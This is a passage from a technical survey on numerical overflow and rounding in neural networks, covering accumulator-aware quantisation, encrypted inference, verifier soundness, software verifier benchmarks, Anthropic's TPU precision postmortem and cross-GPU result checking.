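An integer network stores each value as a whole number q and a scale S, which together represent S × q. A layer multiplies integer inputs by integer weights and adds the products in an integer accumulator. The total then has to become an input for the next layer. *16-bit Precision of Convolutional Neural Networks on Microcontroller Units for 8-bit Costs* (2026) describes this step, called requantisation:

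output = accumulator × (S_in × S_weight / S_out), rounded to 8 or 16 bits.

If the three scales are 0.02, 0.005 and 0.05, the factor is 0.002. An accumulator value of 30,000 then becomes 60, and both integers represent 3.0.

The accumulator is typically 32 bits wide, but a narrower one can be more efficient. *A2Q* (Colbert, Pappalardo and Petri-Koenig, 2023) cites earlier work in which 16-bit accumulators made inference up to twice as fast.

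### Wraparound and clipping

On most processors, integer overflow wraps around. In signed 8-bit integers, for example, 127 + 1 becomes −128 (Hamadouche and Hussain, 2026, *Lyapunov-Guided Training for Hardware-Safe Neural Networks Under Fixed-Point Arithmetic*). A signed 16-bit accumulator holds values from −32,768 to 32,767, so a dot product of 40,000 becomes 40,000 − 65,536 = −25,536. If a ReLU follows, it outputs 0 instead of 40,000.

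When integers wrap around, a partial sum can overflow without harm if the final sum fits. In signed 8-bit arithmetic, 100 + 100 wraps to −56, and subtracting 100 gives −156, which wraps back to 100, the correct answer.

Clipping each partial sum to the largest representable value prevents the change of sign but loses this property. With a maximum of 127, evaluating 100 + 100 − 100 from left to right gives 127 − 100 = 27. Subtracting first gives 100, so the order of addition matters, as it does in floating point.

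Colbert and colleagues measured the effects of wraparound and clipping on a one-layer classifier for handwritten digits, with 784 one-bit pixels and 8-bit weights. The classifier was 91.5 percent accurate with a 32-bit accumulator. Their formula calls for 19 bits, and the rate of overflow grew exponentially as they removed bits below that width. Clipping lowered accuracy less than wraparound did, but the clipped network's accuracy changed when they shuffled the order of the additions.

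Some ordinary processors clip partial sums even when the final accumulator is wide. *The Integer Alibi* (2026) points out that Intel-type chips without certain newer instructions may first add pairs of 8-bit products in a saturating 16-bit register. Two products of 255 × 127 add up to 64,770, about twice what that register can hold.

### Two bounds on the accumulator

Suppose a signed P-bit accumulator adds up the K terms of a dot product between unsigned N-bit inputs x1, …, xK and signed M-bit weights w1, …, wK. Every partial sum, in any order, has magnitude at most |x1w1| + … + |xKwK|, so the accumulator cannot overflow if this total never exceeds 2^(P−1) − 1.

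The simpler bound in A2Q uses only the data types. Each weight has a magnitude of at most 2^(M−1). Each input is at most 2^N − 1, which Colbert and colleagues round up to 2^N, so the condition is

K × 2^N × 2^(M−1) ≤ 2^(P−1) − 1.

For 1,024 products of 8-bit inputs and 8-bit weights, the left side is 2^25. A 26-bit accumulator holds at most 2^25 − 1, one less than this, so the formula requires 27 bits. But with the exact input limit of 255, the total is at most 1,024 × 255 × 128 = 33,423,360. This is below 2^25 − 1 = 33,554,431, so 26 bits are enough.

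Once training has fixed the weights, their actual magnitudes give a tighter bound:

2^N × (|w1| + … + |wK|) ≤ 2^(P−1) − 1.

If the 1,024 weights have an average magnitude of 20, their magnitudes add up to 20,480, and 24 bits are enough. Signed inputs have half the maximum magnitude of unsigned ones, which lowers both bounds by about one bit.

Both bounds hold for every possible input because an 8-bit input cannot exceed 255. The engineer does not need to assume a valid input range, which the floating-point certificates required. The guarantee covers only the accumulator. Requantisation can still saturate values by clipping any result that is too large for the next layer's format.

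*SIRA* (2025) runs interval analysis directly on the integers to set the width of each accumulator on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure. For example, if a layer's outputs lie between −5,000 and 20,000, the paper's formula gives a width of 16 bits.

### Training weights to fit

The second bound can also run in reverse. For 8-bit inputs and a 16-bit accumulator, it limits the sum of the absolute integer weights to 32,767/256, so the sum can be at most 127. A2Q trains each unit to stay within this budget. It writes the unit's weights as

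w = g × v / (|v1| + … + |vK|),

so that the magnitudes of w always add up to g. Training adjusts v and g as usual but caps g at the budget times the weight scale.

Rounding to integers could push the sum back over the limit, so A2Q rounds every weight toward zero. For example, if the limit is 10, six equal weights that sum to the limit are each about 1.67. Rounding to the nearest integer would make each weight 2, for a total of 12, while rounding toward zero makes each weight 1, for a total of 6.

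The budget forces most weights to be zero. Each nonzero integer weight uses at least 1 of the budget of 127, so a neuron with 1,024 inputs can have at most 127 nonzero weights, and at least 87 percent must be zero. These zeros are useful if the hardware can skip them, but many chips skip zeros only when they form a regular pattern, and these zeros don't form one.

Colbert and colleagues trained two image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and two networks that enlarge images. Most lost less than 1 percent of their performance with a 16-bit accumulator. Averaged over the models, up to 92 percent of the weights were zero while the models kept 99.2 percent of their floating-point performance. The compiler estimated that the networks would use up to 2.3 times less FPGA logic than versions with 32-bit accumulators.

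The savings depend on the width of the data. In an earlier version of the paper, *Quantized Neural Networks for Low-Precision Accumulation with Guaranteed Overflow Avoidance*, Colbert, Pappalardo and Petri-Koenig (2023) built single layers and found that a narrower accumulator saved up to 25 percent of the logic with 8-bit data but only up to 1 percent with 3-bit data.

### A looser limit with the same guarantee

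A2Q's bound is stricter than it needs to be, because it assumes that all the products could have the same sign. Colbert, Pappalardo and colleagues (2024), in *A2Q+*, relax it by making each unit's weights sum to zero. If the magnitudes add up to s, the positive weights then add up to s/2 and the negative ones to −s/2. With inputs from 0 to 255, the dot product is largest when every positive weight meets 255 and every negative weight meets 0, which gives 255 × s/2. In general the condition becomes

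s ≤ (2^P − 2)/(2^N − 1).

For 8-bit inputs and a 16-bit accumulator, the budget rises from 127 to 256. Rounding toward zero can make the sum of the integer weights slightly different from zero, but the guarantee still holds because rounding can only shrink the positive and negative totals.

A2Q+ also starts training from better weights. In the pretrained ResNet18 and ResNet34 classifiers, only about half the units met the 16-bit limit, and fewer than a tenth met the 12-bit one. A2Q+ finds the closest weights that meet the limit by subtracting the same amount from every weight's magnitude and setting weights with magnitudes smaller than that amount to zero.

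The table gives the accuracy of networks with 4-bit weights and activations on ImageNet, a large set of photographs. With 32-bit accumulators, ResNet18 scored 70.2 percent and ResNet50 75.9 percent.

| Accumulator | ResNet18, A2Q | ResNet18, A2Q+ | ResNet50, A2Q | ResNet50, A2Q+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 69.2 | 69.8 | 76.0 | 76.0 |
| 14 bits | 60.3 | 67.1 | 73.8 | 75.7 |
| 12 bits | 35.5 | 56.4 | 55.0 | 72.0 |

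At 12 bits, 11.7 of the 17 points that ResNet50 gained came from the better starting weights, and the rest came from the looser limit. With A2Q+, 84 percent of ResNet50's weights were zero at 12 bits, compared with 44 percent at 16 bits.

*Adapting DNNs to Embrace Voltage Scaling Induced Errors via Accumulation-Aware Quantization* (2026) applies the zero-sum bound to chips that run at very low voltage, where the highest bits of the accumulator become unreliable and the hardware masks them. The safe width depends on the clock frequency, so the method fine-tunes the network for an accumulator whose effective width varies.

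### Language models

Retraining a large language model to fit an accumulator takes a lot of compute. *Accumulator-Aware Post-Training Quantization for Large Language Models* (Colbert, Franco and colleagues, 2024) instead enforces the accumulator's limit while converting an already trained model to integers. Its method, AXE, extends algorithms that round the weights one at a time and adjust the remaining weights to compensate for each rounding error. AXE keeps separate running totals of the positive and negative integer weights, and clips each new weight so that neither total exceeds its limit. With unsigned 8-bit activations and a 16-bit accumulator, each total can reach 128 in magnitude. If the positive weights already add up to 125 and the algorithm would next choose 6, AXE chooses 3.

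A dot product in a language model can have more than ten thousand terms, but the budget does not grow with the length. With 8,192 weights, a budget of 256 units allows an average magnitude of only 0.03. AXE therefore divides the sum into tiles of 128 terms, each with its own 16-bit accumulator and its own budget, which allows an average magnitude of 2. A wider accumulator then adds up the tiles. For 8,192 terms, it needs 16 + 13 − 7 = 22 bits.

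The researchers tested this with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations. With one of the two rounding algorithms, narrowing the tile accumulators from 32 to 16 bits raised the perplexity (lower is better) of the smallest Pythia model, which has 70 million parameters, from 56.8 to 76.4. For the 12-billion-parameter model, it rose only from 7.9 to 8.0. With the other algorithm, Llama 3 8B averaged 59.3 percent on four reasoning tests with 16-bit tile accumulators, compared with 59.7 percent with 32-bit ones and 62.4 percent in float16. Shrinking the activations to 4 bits also guarantees that 16 bits are enough, but it lowered the average to 56.1 percent.

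The models were much less accurate without tiles. A Pythia model with one billion parameters had a perplexity of 12.7 with 16-bit tiles and 32,601 with one 16-bit accumulator for the whole sum. The single-accumulator version was guaranteed never to overflow, but it was useless. When designers build the guarantee into a model, a limit that is too tight lowers accuracy instead of making a proof fail, so they still have to measure accuracy separately.

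According to Colbert and colleagues, software libraries that offer 16-bit accumulation typically switch it off if tests show too many overflows. AXE's limit makes such tests unnecessary.

Overflow can also occur before the multiplication, when a program expands stored 4-bit weights to 8 bits. *LiquidGEMM* (2025), a program for running language models on GPUs, prevents this by limiting the scale that multiplies each weight to at most 16. A 4-bit weight is at most 15, so the product is at most 240, which fits in an unsigned 8-bit integer.

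### Fixed-point formats with a guaranteed error

The accumulator bounds rule out overflow but do not limit how much the integer network's outputs can differ from the original's. Sound fixed-point quantisation prevents overflow and also bounds this difference. A fixed-point number is an integer with an implied binary point. It has one bit for the sign, I bits for the whole part, which determine the range, and F bits for the fraction, which determine the rounding error.

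In *Sound Mixed Fixed-Point Quantization of Neural Networks* (2023), Lohar, Jeangoudoux, Volkova and Darulova presented an automatic method for quantizing the small networks that control machines. The user gives the input ranges and the largest acceptable output error. Range analysis then shows how many whole-number bits each value needs. For example, a value between −5.2 and 11.7 needs four, provided the range allows for rounding error. The fraction bits are harder to choose because an error in one layer passes through all the later ones.

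For example, suppose that each unit in a hidden layer rounds its result to F fraction bits, and that the output unit's weights have magnitudes that add up to 8. The output is rounded to G bits. If the weights and inputs are exact and nothing else is rounded, the output error is at most

8 × 2^-(F+1) + 2^-(G+1).

For an error limit of 0.01, both F = 9 with G = 8 and F = 10 with G = 7 are enough. The first choice uses fewer bits in total if the hidden layer has many units, because it saves one bit per unit. A deeper network has too many combinations to try by hand. Lohar and colleagues therefore express the choice as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear conditions in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. A solver searches for the assignment that uses the fewest bits while meeting the error limit.

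A range estimated from data does not guarantee that computed values will stay within it. Hamadouche and Hussain trained a small transformer on MNIST using fixed-point arithmetic that wraps around. More than 11 percent of its activations overflowed, and its accuracy was close to chance. They then rescaled the hidden state whenever its mean square rose from one layer to the next or passed a threshold. They set the threshold at 1.2 times the 99th percentile of the values measured on the training data. The overflow rate fell below 0.012 percent, and accuracy at 12 bits recovered to about 87 percent.

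This is a large improvement, but overflow still occurred. A limit on the mean square allows one entry to be large. The rescaling also comes after the conversion to fixed point, so it cannot correct a value that has already wrapped around.

### Overflow in encrypted inference

Relying on a sampled range can have much worse consequences when a network runs on encrypted data. A client encrypts an image or a record and sends it to a server, which runs the network without being able to read the data. Only the client can decrypt the answer. The most common scheme for this, CKKS, supports addition, multiplication and shifting the entries of an array, but not comparison, so it cannot compute ReLU directly. Engineers replace each activation with a polynomial that closely matches it on a chosen interval.

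The polynomial diverges outside that interval. For example, (x² + x + 1/8)/2 is within 0.0625 of ReLU on [−1, 1], but at x = 10 it gives about 55 instead of 10. If the next layer applies the same polynomial to 55, the result is over 1,500. Practical networks use polynomials of degree 27 to 247, which grow far faster. The encrypted values also have a limited range and wrap around beyond it. The server cannot detect this, so the error stays hidden until the client decrypts the answer.

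Designers usually choose the intervals by running sample data through the network, sometimes adding a safety margin. Kern, Manino and colleagues (2026), in *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows*, tested networks built this way. They used gradients to search for small rotations, shifts and noise that would push an activation out of its interval. The table gives the share of inputs that pushed an activation out of its interval before and after these changes.

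| Network | Intervals sampled from | Tested on | Unchanged inputs | Altered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring | HELOC, first half | HELOC, second half | 0% | 0.05% |
| Digits | MNIST | USPS | 5.18% | 12.30% |
| Small image classifier | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 0% | 0.10% |
| Larger image classifier | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 0% | 46.70% |

The larger image classifier had no range violations on new, unaltered images, but rotations of up to 17 degrees and noise of up to 6 percent of the pixel range caused violations on almost half the images. The digit classifier went out of range even without an adversary, when it was given handwritten digits from a different collection.

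Kern and colleagues describe these 47 percent as corrupted outputs, but they counted inputs that left an interval, and a slight violation may not corrupt the output. They ran a subset of the MNIST cases through the real encrypted computation, and all of those gave arithmetic errors.

### A certified design for encrypted networks

To remove the violations, Kern and colleagues replace the sampled intervals with proven ones. They build the encrypted network one layer at a time:

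1. A verifier bounds the input of each activation over all valid inputs to the network.
2. An algorithm fits a polynomial to the activation on that interval and bounds its largest error, ε.
3. The verifier treats the activation's output as the true value plus an unknown error of up to ε, and uses this to bound the next layer.

The third step is essential because the polynomials shift later values away from those of the original network. A second analysis bounds the total difference between the outputs of the two networks. In the tests, the values in every certified network stayed within their intervals.

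Proven intervals are wider than sampled ones, which makes the polynomials less accurate. Giving each neuron its own polynomial, instead of one per layer, and using GELU instead of ReLU recovers much of the lost accuracy. Separate polynomials cut the error by a factor of at least 4.7 on one benchmark. Polynomials match GELU much better than ReLU because GELU is smooth, while ReLU has a corner at zero. For an MNIST network with four layers of 256 units, the proven error was 2.93 with ReLU and 0.0003 with GELU.

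The next table shows GELU networks. The times are for encrypted inference on a laptop-class processor.

| Network | Neurons | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, polynomial | Proven output error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring | 96 | 72.25% | 72.25% | 0.000004 | 1 s |
| MNIST | 1,024 | 98.93% | 98.93% | 0.0003 | 39 s |
| CIFAR-10, small | about 1,700 | 69.56% | 69.50% | 0.93 | 119 s |
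| CIFAR-10, larger | about 3,100 | 77.28% | 75.13% | 18.64 | 191 s |

For MNIST, the proven error bound guarantees that the polynomials leave the decision unchanged whenever the winning score leads by more than about 0.0006. For the larger CIFAR-10 network, the lead would have to exceed 37, but the scores observed on the dataset ranged only from −14.7 to 20.3, so the certificate rules out overflow but cannot guarantee that any decision on the dataset is unchanged. The largest network tested, which predicts the remaining life of aircraft parts, has 10,300 neurons and a proven error bound of 9.28 on outputs that range up to about 616.

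The proof does not account for the random noise that encryption adds. Kern and colleagues measured this noise on sample data, and it was about 0.0001 for the CIFAR-10 networks. The analysis also assumes that the numerically computed eigenvalues are correct. All the networks are shallow by current standards, and the researchers expect the bounds to become loose in deeper ones.

The intervals hold only for valid inputs, such as images with every pixel between 0 and 1. The server cannot check this because it receives only encrypted data, so the client's software has to enforce the limits before encrypting the input.

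## Checking the code and hardware that run the network

A certificate describes a network as a graph of operations with known arithmetic. In a car or a data centre, the network runs as a compiled program on a particular chip, where the arithmetic may differ from what the engineer analysed. The proof can then still be correct but not apply to the values the device computes.

### What can differ

The file that stores a network leaves much of the arithmetic open. ONNX, the exchange format that RANUM and many other tools read, does not fix the order of operations, as Manino and colleagues point out, so two programs can run the same file and return different results. An engineer should check at least the following:

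- Order of summation: a library may add the terms of a dot product one by one, in pairs, or in blocks that suit the hardware.
- Algorithm: a library may compute a convolution with a Fourier transform or with Winograd's method, which combines inputs before multiplying them. Both produce intermediate values that the usual formula does not.
- Fused operations: many processors can multiply and add in one step, with one rounding instead of two.
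- Precision: a compiler may carry out a 16-bit operation in float32 if that is faster on the chip.
- Subnormals: the hardware may keep them or flush them to zero, and the machine learning library may choose the setting, as TensorFlow did on Murray's test machine.
- Mathematical functions: exponentials, logarithms and tanh come from a library, and different libraries may return slightly different results.
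- Parallel execution: a GPU splits a long sum among many threads, and the order of addition can depend on when each thread finishes. According to *TAO*, even repeated runs on the same GPU can give slightly different outputs.

A fused multiply-add is usually more accurate than two separate steps, but it can invalidate a certificate. Suppose a float32 program computes √(x² − y²) for inputs with x ≥ y ≥ 0. If the program rounds both squares before subtracting, the difference is never negative, because rounding never reverses the order of two numbers. A compiler may instead round only y² and compute x × x − y² in one fused step. For x = y = 1 + 5 × 2^-14, the rounded y² is slightly larger than the exact x², so the fused step gives about −2.6 × 10^-8 and the square root is NaN.

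Extra precision can also hide a fault during testing. The product 300 × 300 overflows in float16. If the compiler keeps the product in float32 until the program divides it by 10, the result is 9,000, but if it stores the product in float16 first, the result is infinity.

### Sound bounds that miss the computed value

A few verifiers use the outward rounding described earlier, which keeps the exact result inside each interval. But Szász proved in 2025, with Balázs Bánhelyi and Márk Jelasity, that such an interval need not contain the result that the deployed program computes. *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks* (Szász, 2026) summarises this result.

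The sum of 2^53, 1 and 1 is enough to show this. Just above 2^53, neighbouring float64 numbers are 2 apart. A verifier might add the three numbers in one order and the deployed program in another:

| Order | Float64 result | Interval, rounded outward |
|---|---|---|
| (1 + 1) + 2^53 | 2^53 + 2 | [2^53 + 2, 2^53 + 2] |
| (2^53 + 1) + 1 | 2^53 | [2^53, 2^53 + 4] |

In the first order, both additions are exact, so the interval is the single number 2^53 + 2. In the second, 2^53 + 1 is a tie that rounds down to 2^53, and adding the other 1 gives 2^53 again. If the verifier uses the first order and the program uses the second, the program's result lies outside the verifier's interval, even though that interval contains the exact sum. If the program then subtracts 2^53 and divides by the difference, it divides by 0, while the verifier calculates a divisor of 2.

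Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity also showed that an attacker can build networks that exploit this gap, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable.

One solution is to make the verifier use exactly the same order of operations and number format as the deployed program. In the example, the interval for the second order does contain the program's result. This method requires a known, fixed order, which GPUs often don't have.

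Another solution is a bound that holds for every order. Trying each order separately is not practical, since there are more than 34 million ways to add just ten numbers. The error bound for sums from the first section covers all of them at once, and Murray's bounds work in the same way. For the three numbers here, it allows an error of

((1 + 2^-53)² − 1) × (2^53 + 2),

which is just over 2. Every order must therefore give a result between about 2^53 and 2^53 + 4. The same formula covers dot products that use fused multiply-adds, because fusing only removes roundings. It does not cover Winograd's method, which computes different sums and products.

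Allowing for every order of operations widens the interval, which has to cover the worst order even if the hardware never uses it. Szász reports an algorithm that accounts for the order of operations and two new verifiers that use it, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic. According to Szász, they are the only verifiers that can bound the errors in the manipulated networks. Szász was still preparing this work for publication in February 2026 and gave no figures for how tight the bounds are or how large a network the tools can handle.

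### Rounding errors inside the verifier

A verifier is also a floating-point program, and many verifiers do not round outward. *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, which Tsao and Talbot presented at a workshop in July 2026, reports preliminary tests in which rounding caused several leading verifiers to give unsound results on networks that encoded logic puzzles.

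Moving a verifier from a CPU to a GPU can remove a protection. PyRAT is one of the few verifiers that round outward, but only its CPU version does so. Its GPU version relies on PyTorch, which does not let programs control the direction of rounding.

Tsao and Talbot propose a GPU solver called JET that rounds interval bounds outward. It divides the input region into boxes, narrows the interval for each neuron, and discards boxes that cannot contain a counterexample. If a box becomes narrower than 10^-6 and is still undecided, JET reports it as unknown. Outward rounding accounts for rounding errors in the verifier, so JET's intervals enclose the results of exact arithmetic. However, a deployed network that adds in a different order could still produce a value outside those intervals.

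Even a machine-checked proof about a verifier may leave out rounding. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (2026) describes a proof about the part of the verifier VERAPAK that divides the input region into smaller pieces. The engine is a Python program that uses floating-point numbers, but the proof uses real numbers because the solver that checks it becomes very slow on floating-point arithmetic and often times out. The paper acknowledges this gap. The difference can matter when a program keeps halving an interval. In exact arithmetic the midpoint always lies strictly between the two ends, but there is no floating-point number between two neighbouring ones.

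### Verifying the C program

An engineer can close some of these gaps by analysing the program's own code. Tools such as onnx2c and keras2c turn a network into plain C for use on small devices, which makes the order of operations explicit. A software verifier takes the code and a claim about it, such as "the output is never negative", and tries to prove the claim for every possible input or find an input that violates it. Because the verifier models floating-point arithmetic, it can find errors that an exact-arithmetic analysis would miss.

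The SoftSign function from the first section, x/(|x| + 1), shows how such an error arises. Manino and colleagues wrote it in C and claimed that a larger input never gives a smaller output. The claim fails in float32 at 15 and the numbers just above it, which are 2^-20 apart:

| x | Computed x + 1 | Computed SoftSign |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 16 | 0.9375 |
| 15 + 2^-20 | 16 | 0.93750006 |
| 15 + 2 × 2^-20 | 16 + 2 × 2^-20 | 0.9375 |
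| 15 + 3 × 2^-20 | 16 + 4 × 2^-20 | 0.93749994 |
| 15 + 4 × 2^-20 | 16 + 4 × 2^-20 | 0.9375 |

Above 16, float32 numbers are twice as far apart, so x + 1 must be rounded in the second and fourth rows. The divisor rounds down in the second row, making the result too large, and rounds up in the fourth, making the result too small. The true function rises by about 4 × 10^-9 per step, far less than these errors.

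### How well software verifiers perform

Manino and colleagues' benchmark for software verifiers, mentioned earlier, is called NeuroCodeBench 2.0. Each of its 912 tasks is one C file with a claim about the code's output, and 450 of the claims are true. For functions with a single input, the researchers found the right answer by trying every float32 value. Many of the other tasks were built so that the answer is known.

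For 125 of the tasks labelled true, the label comes from verifiers that assume exact arithmetic, so some of these labels could be wrong. The researchers did check the 208 false claims from the same source by running the known counterexamples on the C code, and they dropped 2 for which no counterexample still worked.

They gave each of the eight verifiers 15 minutes per task. The tools averaged 11 percent correct and 3 percent incorrect verdicts, as noted earlier, but they differed greatly:

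| Verifier | Correct | Called a true claim false | Called a false claim true |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 0 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 0 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 0 | 10 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 0 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 |

PeSCo's ten errors are the most serious for certification, because an engineer who trusted those verdicts would approve a faulty program, while a false alarm only wastes time. Almost all the incorrect verdicts came within the first few seconds, so there is more reason to doubt a quick answer.

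The next table gives the average results for each type of task and the number of tasks ESBMC solved. Among the tools that made no errors, ESBMC gave the highest number of correct verdicts. Manino and colleagues are among its developers, but they ran the competition version without changes.

| Type of task | Tasks | Correct | Incorrect | Solved by ESBMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single layers | 86 | 42% | 4% | 72 |
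| Activation functions | 57 | 25% | 16% | 27 |
| Mathematical functions | 58 | 16% | 14% | 25 |
| Lipschitz-bounded networks | 108 | 9.8% | 0% | 16 |
| Logic puzzles as ReLU networks | 96 | 7.6% | 4.4% | 16 |
| Polynomial approximation | 96 | 6.6% | 0% | 6 |
| Hopfield networks | 80 | 5.9% | 3.8% | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 296 | 3% | 0% | 0 |
| Probability density | 35 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The single layers have only 2 to 10 values each. The last two rows come from a competition for neural network verifiers and contain networks of 64 to 512 neurons, for tasks such as docking a spacecraft. Only CBMC solved any of these.

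ESBMC ran out of time even on small networks. It solved 16 tasks on the Lipschitz-bounded networks, whose layers are 4 to 24 units wide. Ten of those tasks were on networks of width 4. The other six, on wider networks, all had false claims, which a single counterexample can disprove.

These tasks test claims about outputs, such as a bound or a symmetry, and don't directly measure how well the tools prove that intermediate values are finite.

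### Ambiguous mathematical functions

Many of the false alarms came from functions such as the exponential. The C99 language standard leaves the accuracy of these functions, and even of basic arithmetic, to the implementer, so a verifier cannot determine exactly what exp(x) returns from the network's code alone. CBMC often assumes that a library function can return any number at all, or any number within a plausible range, such as −1 to 1 for a cosine. It then reports counterexamples that no actual library would produce. These functions don't explain all of its errors, since it also gave 24 false alarms on ReLU networks that don't call them.

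Manino and colleagues tried to remove the ambiguity by giving the tools C code for the functions. They used two libraries: MUSL, whose results usually have only small errors, and CORE-MATH, whose results are correctly rounded. Adding up the verdicts of all eight tools gives these totals:

| Functions supplied | Correct verdicts | Incorrect verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 793 | 225 |
| MUSL | 716 | 95 |
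| CORE-MATH | 718 | 103 |

The supplied library code more than halved the number of incorrect verdicts but did not help the tools solve more tasks. With MUSL, false alarms from CBMC and Pinaka fell from 203 to 30. However, three other tools stopped giving any verdicts, ESBMC produced three false alarms, and PeSCo accepted 27 false claims, up from 10. The extra code also gives a verifier more to analyse. The proof applies to the deployed program only if that program uses the same library that was supplied to the verifier.

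### Changes from year to year

A newer version of a verifier can make more errors than an older one. Manino and colleagues ran their benchmark on the versions of ESBMC from nine editions of SV-COMP, an annual competition for software verifiers. The 2023 version gave 295 incorrect verdicts, and in 210 of them it accepted a false claim. The developers traced a sharp rise in such errors to a mistake in their implementation of k-induction, a method for proving properties of loops. They noticed the mistake only when they tested the tool on an earlier version of the benchmark.

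The 2024 version made no errors but gave only 162 correct verdicts, down from 436 the year before. The 2025 version gave 231 correct verdicts but again accepted ten false claims. SV-COMP added NeuroCodeBench 2.0 to its official tasks for the 2026 edition. That year's ESBMC gave 114 correct verdicts and no incorrect ones, and ran out of time on the other 798 tasks. Some other verifiers improved in 2026, though less than they had when the first version of the benchmark entered the competition. A certificate that relies on a software verifier should therefore name the version, and ideally a second tool should confirm the result.

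### Finding the valid range in a larger program

A network is usually a small part of a larger program that reads a sensor, prepares the data and acts on the result. To prove that the network's values are finite, the engineer needs to know which inputs the rest of the program can pass to it. Lohar, Jeangoudoux and colleagues developed a method for a similar problem in ordinary numerical software (*A Two-Phase Approach for Conditional Floating-Point Verification*). It separates a program's numerical kernels, the functions that do most of the arithmetic, from the code around them.

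Lohar (2023), in *Expanding the Horizons of Finite-Precision Analysis*, describes how the two phases work:

1. An analyser called Astrée examines the whole program and calculates a range for each input of a kernel. Astrée is an industrial tool that can handle large programs, and its ranges are sound, but they are sometimes infinite. In that case, the method runs the program on many generated inputs and records the smallest and largest values that reach the kernel.
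2. A second tool, Daisy, analyses each kernel by itself, using the ranges from the first phase. It tries to prove that no operation produces infinity or NaN and that cancellation causes no large rounding errors. If Daisy gives a warning, CBMC checks whether any input in the range can really cause the problem.

Random inputs often miss the extremes of a range, so Lohar tested a guided search that tries inputs close to those that have already widened a range.

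The method ruled out infinity and NaN in 16 of 24 kernels, from C and C++ programs with more than 2,000 lines of code. Only 3 of the 16 proofs were sound for the whole program. The other 13 depend on ranges recorded in test runs, which may be too narrow. If the largest value seen in testing was 7 and a real input produces 12, the proof does not apply. Such a proof still covers more than the tests, because it holds for every value in the recorded range.

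These programs were general numerical software, not neural networks. The same approach could supply the valid input range that a network's certificate assumes, but it would need a tool that can handle the network's size in place of Daisy.

### A precision mismatch at Anthropic

A proof about source code also depends on the compiler preserving the code's arithmetic. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a compiler that did not. Three faults lowered the quality of the Claude language models' answers in August and September 2025, and one of them began with a mismatch between number formats.

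A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for each possible next token and picks one. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model should always pick the most probable token. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its software for TPUs, Google's AI chips, sometimes dropped that token at temperature zero, and engineers added a workaround.

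The cause was a compiler setting, on by default, that allows extra precision. The model calculated its probabilities in bfloat16, but the TPU's vector processor works natively in float32, so the compiler ran some operations in float32 to save time. Operations that should have identified the same token as most probable then ran at different precisions and could produce different results.

As a simplified example of how a token can disappear, suppose the highest probability is 0.4004. One step finds this maximum in float32, and the next keeps only the tokens whose bfloat16 probability is at least as large as that maximum. In bfloat16, 0.4004 rounds down to about 0.40039, so the second step drops the most probable token.

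In August 2025, the engineers rewrote the code to fix the mismatch and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer needed. Removing it exposed a second fault, in the compiler. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens. The method was supposed to be inaccurate only for unlikely tokens, but for certain batch sizes and model configurations it returned completely wrong results.

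The compiler fault was hard to reproduce. It could appear or disappear depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. The same code gave correct results on CPUs. Anthropic confirmed that the fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and believes it may have affected two other models. The company switched to an exact method for finding the top tokens and moved more operations to float32, which made the system slightly less efficient.

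The original mismatch was a precision failure, not an overflow. In the simplified example, every value is finite and as accurate as its format allows, but the decision is wrong. A certificate that all values are finite would not have ruled out the error. Ordinary quality tests did not reveal it either, partly because the models often recover from a single bad token.

### Comparing results across machines

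If the arithmetic varies between machines, an engineer can check whether two results agree within the error that rounding could cause. *TAO* presents a system that does this for customers who pay a provider to run a network and want to know that the provider ran the agreed model rather than a cheaper one. A rerun on a different GPU will rarely match to the last bit, so the system needs a tolerance for each operation.

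The method uses two kinds of error limit. The first is a worst-case rounding bound, calculated from each operation's actual inputs. The second is an empirical threshold, set by running the model on several types of GPU in advance and recording how much each operation's results differ. For transformers, the empirical thresholds were 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the worst-case bounds.

Worst-case bounds for a whole network would be far too loose, so the system reduces a dispute to a single operation:

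1. The provider publishes its result together with cryptographic fingerprints of the input and output. Similar fingerprints identify the model's weights and its graph.
2. Anyone may rerun the model. If the results differ by more than the empirical thresholds allow, the person who reran it can challenge the provider.
3. The provider divides the graph into parts, and the challenger picks out the first part whose output differs too much. They repeat this within that part until one operation remains. With ten parts per round, a graph of 1,000 operations takes three rounds.
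4. Both sides now agree on the operation's inputs. Either the worst-case bound settles the dispute, or a committee reruns the operation and votes using the empirical threshold.

The researchers tested the system on four models, including the language model Qwen3-8B and the image generator Stable Diffusion, with four types of GPU. They also simulated a dishonest provider who changed intermediate values while trying to stay within the tolerances. With the empirical thresholds, none of these attacks succeeded and no honest result failed the check. With worst-case bounds alone, up to 2.4 percent of the attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded. Normal operation took about 0.3 percent longer on that model.

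The worst-case bounds hold for any order of addition, provided the hardware follows IEEE 754 and rounds to nearest. The empirical thresholds are not guaranteed to hold, because an unusual input or a new chip could produce a larger difference between honest runs than any seen during calibration. The committee's verdict also depends on most of its members being honest.

Once a network has a certificate, such a comparison can help confirm that the deployed hardware follows the error model the proof assumes. It cannot replace the proof, because it only detects disagreement. If every GPU overflows at the same operation and clips the result to the same value, the results match and the check passes. Detecting that fault requires bounding the values themselves or monitoring them at run time.

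## Numerical evidence and run-time protection in safety-critical systems

A certificate can rest on an assumption that turns out to be false, so a safety-critical system also needs a plan for handling values the certificate rules out. The lack of such a plan contributed to two well-documented accidents involving conventional software.

### Ariane 5: a value out of range

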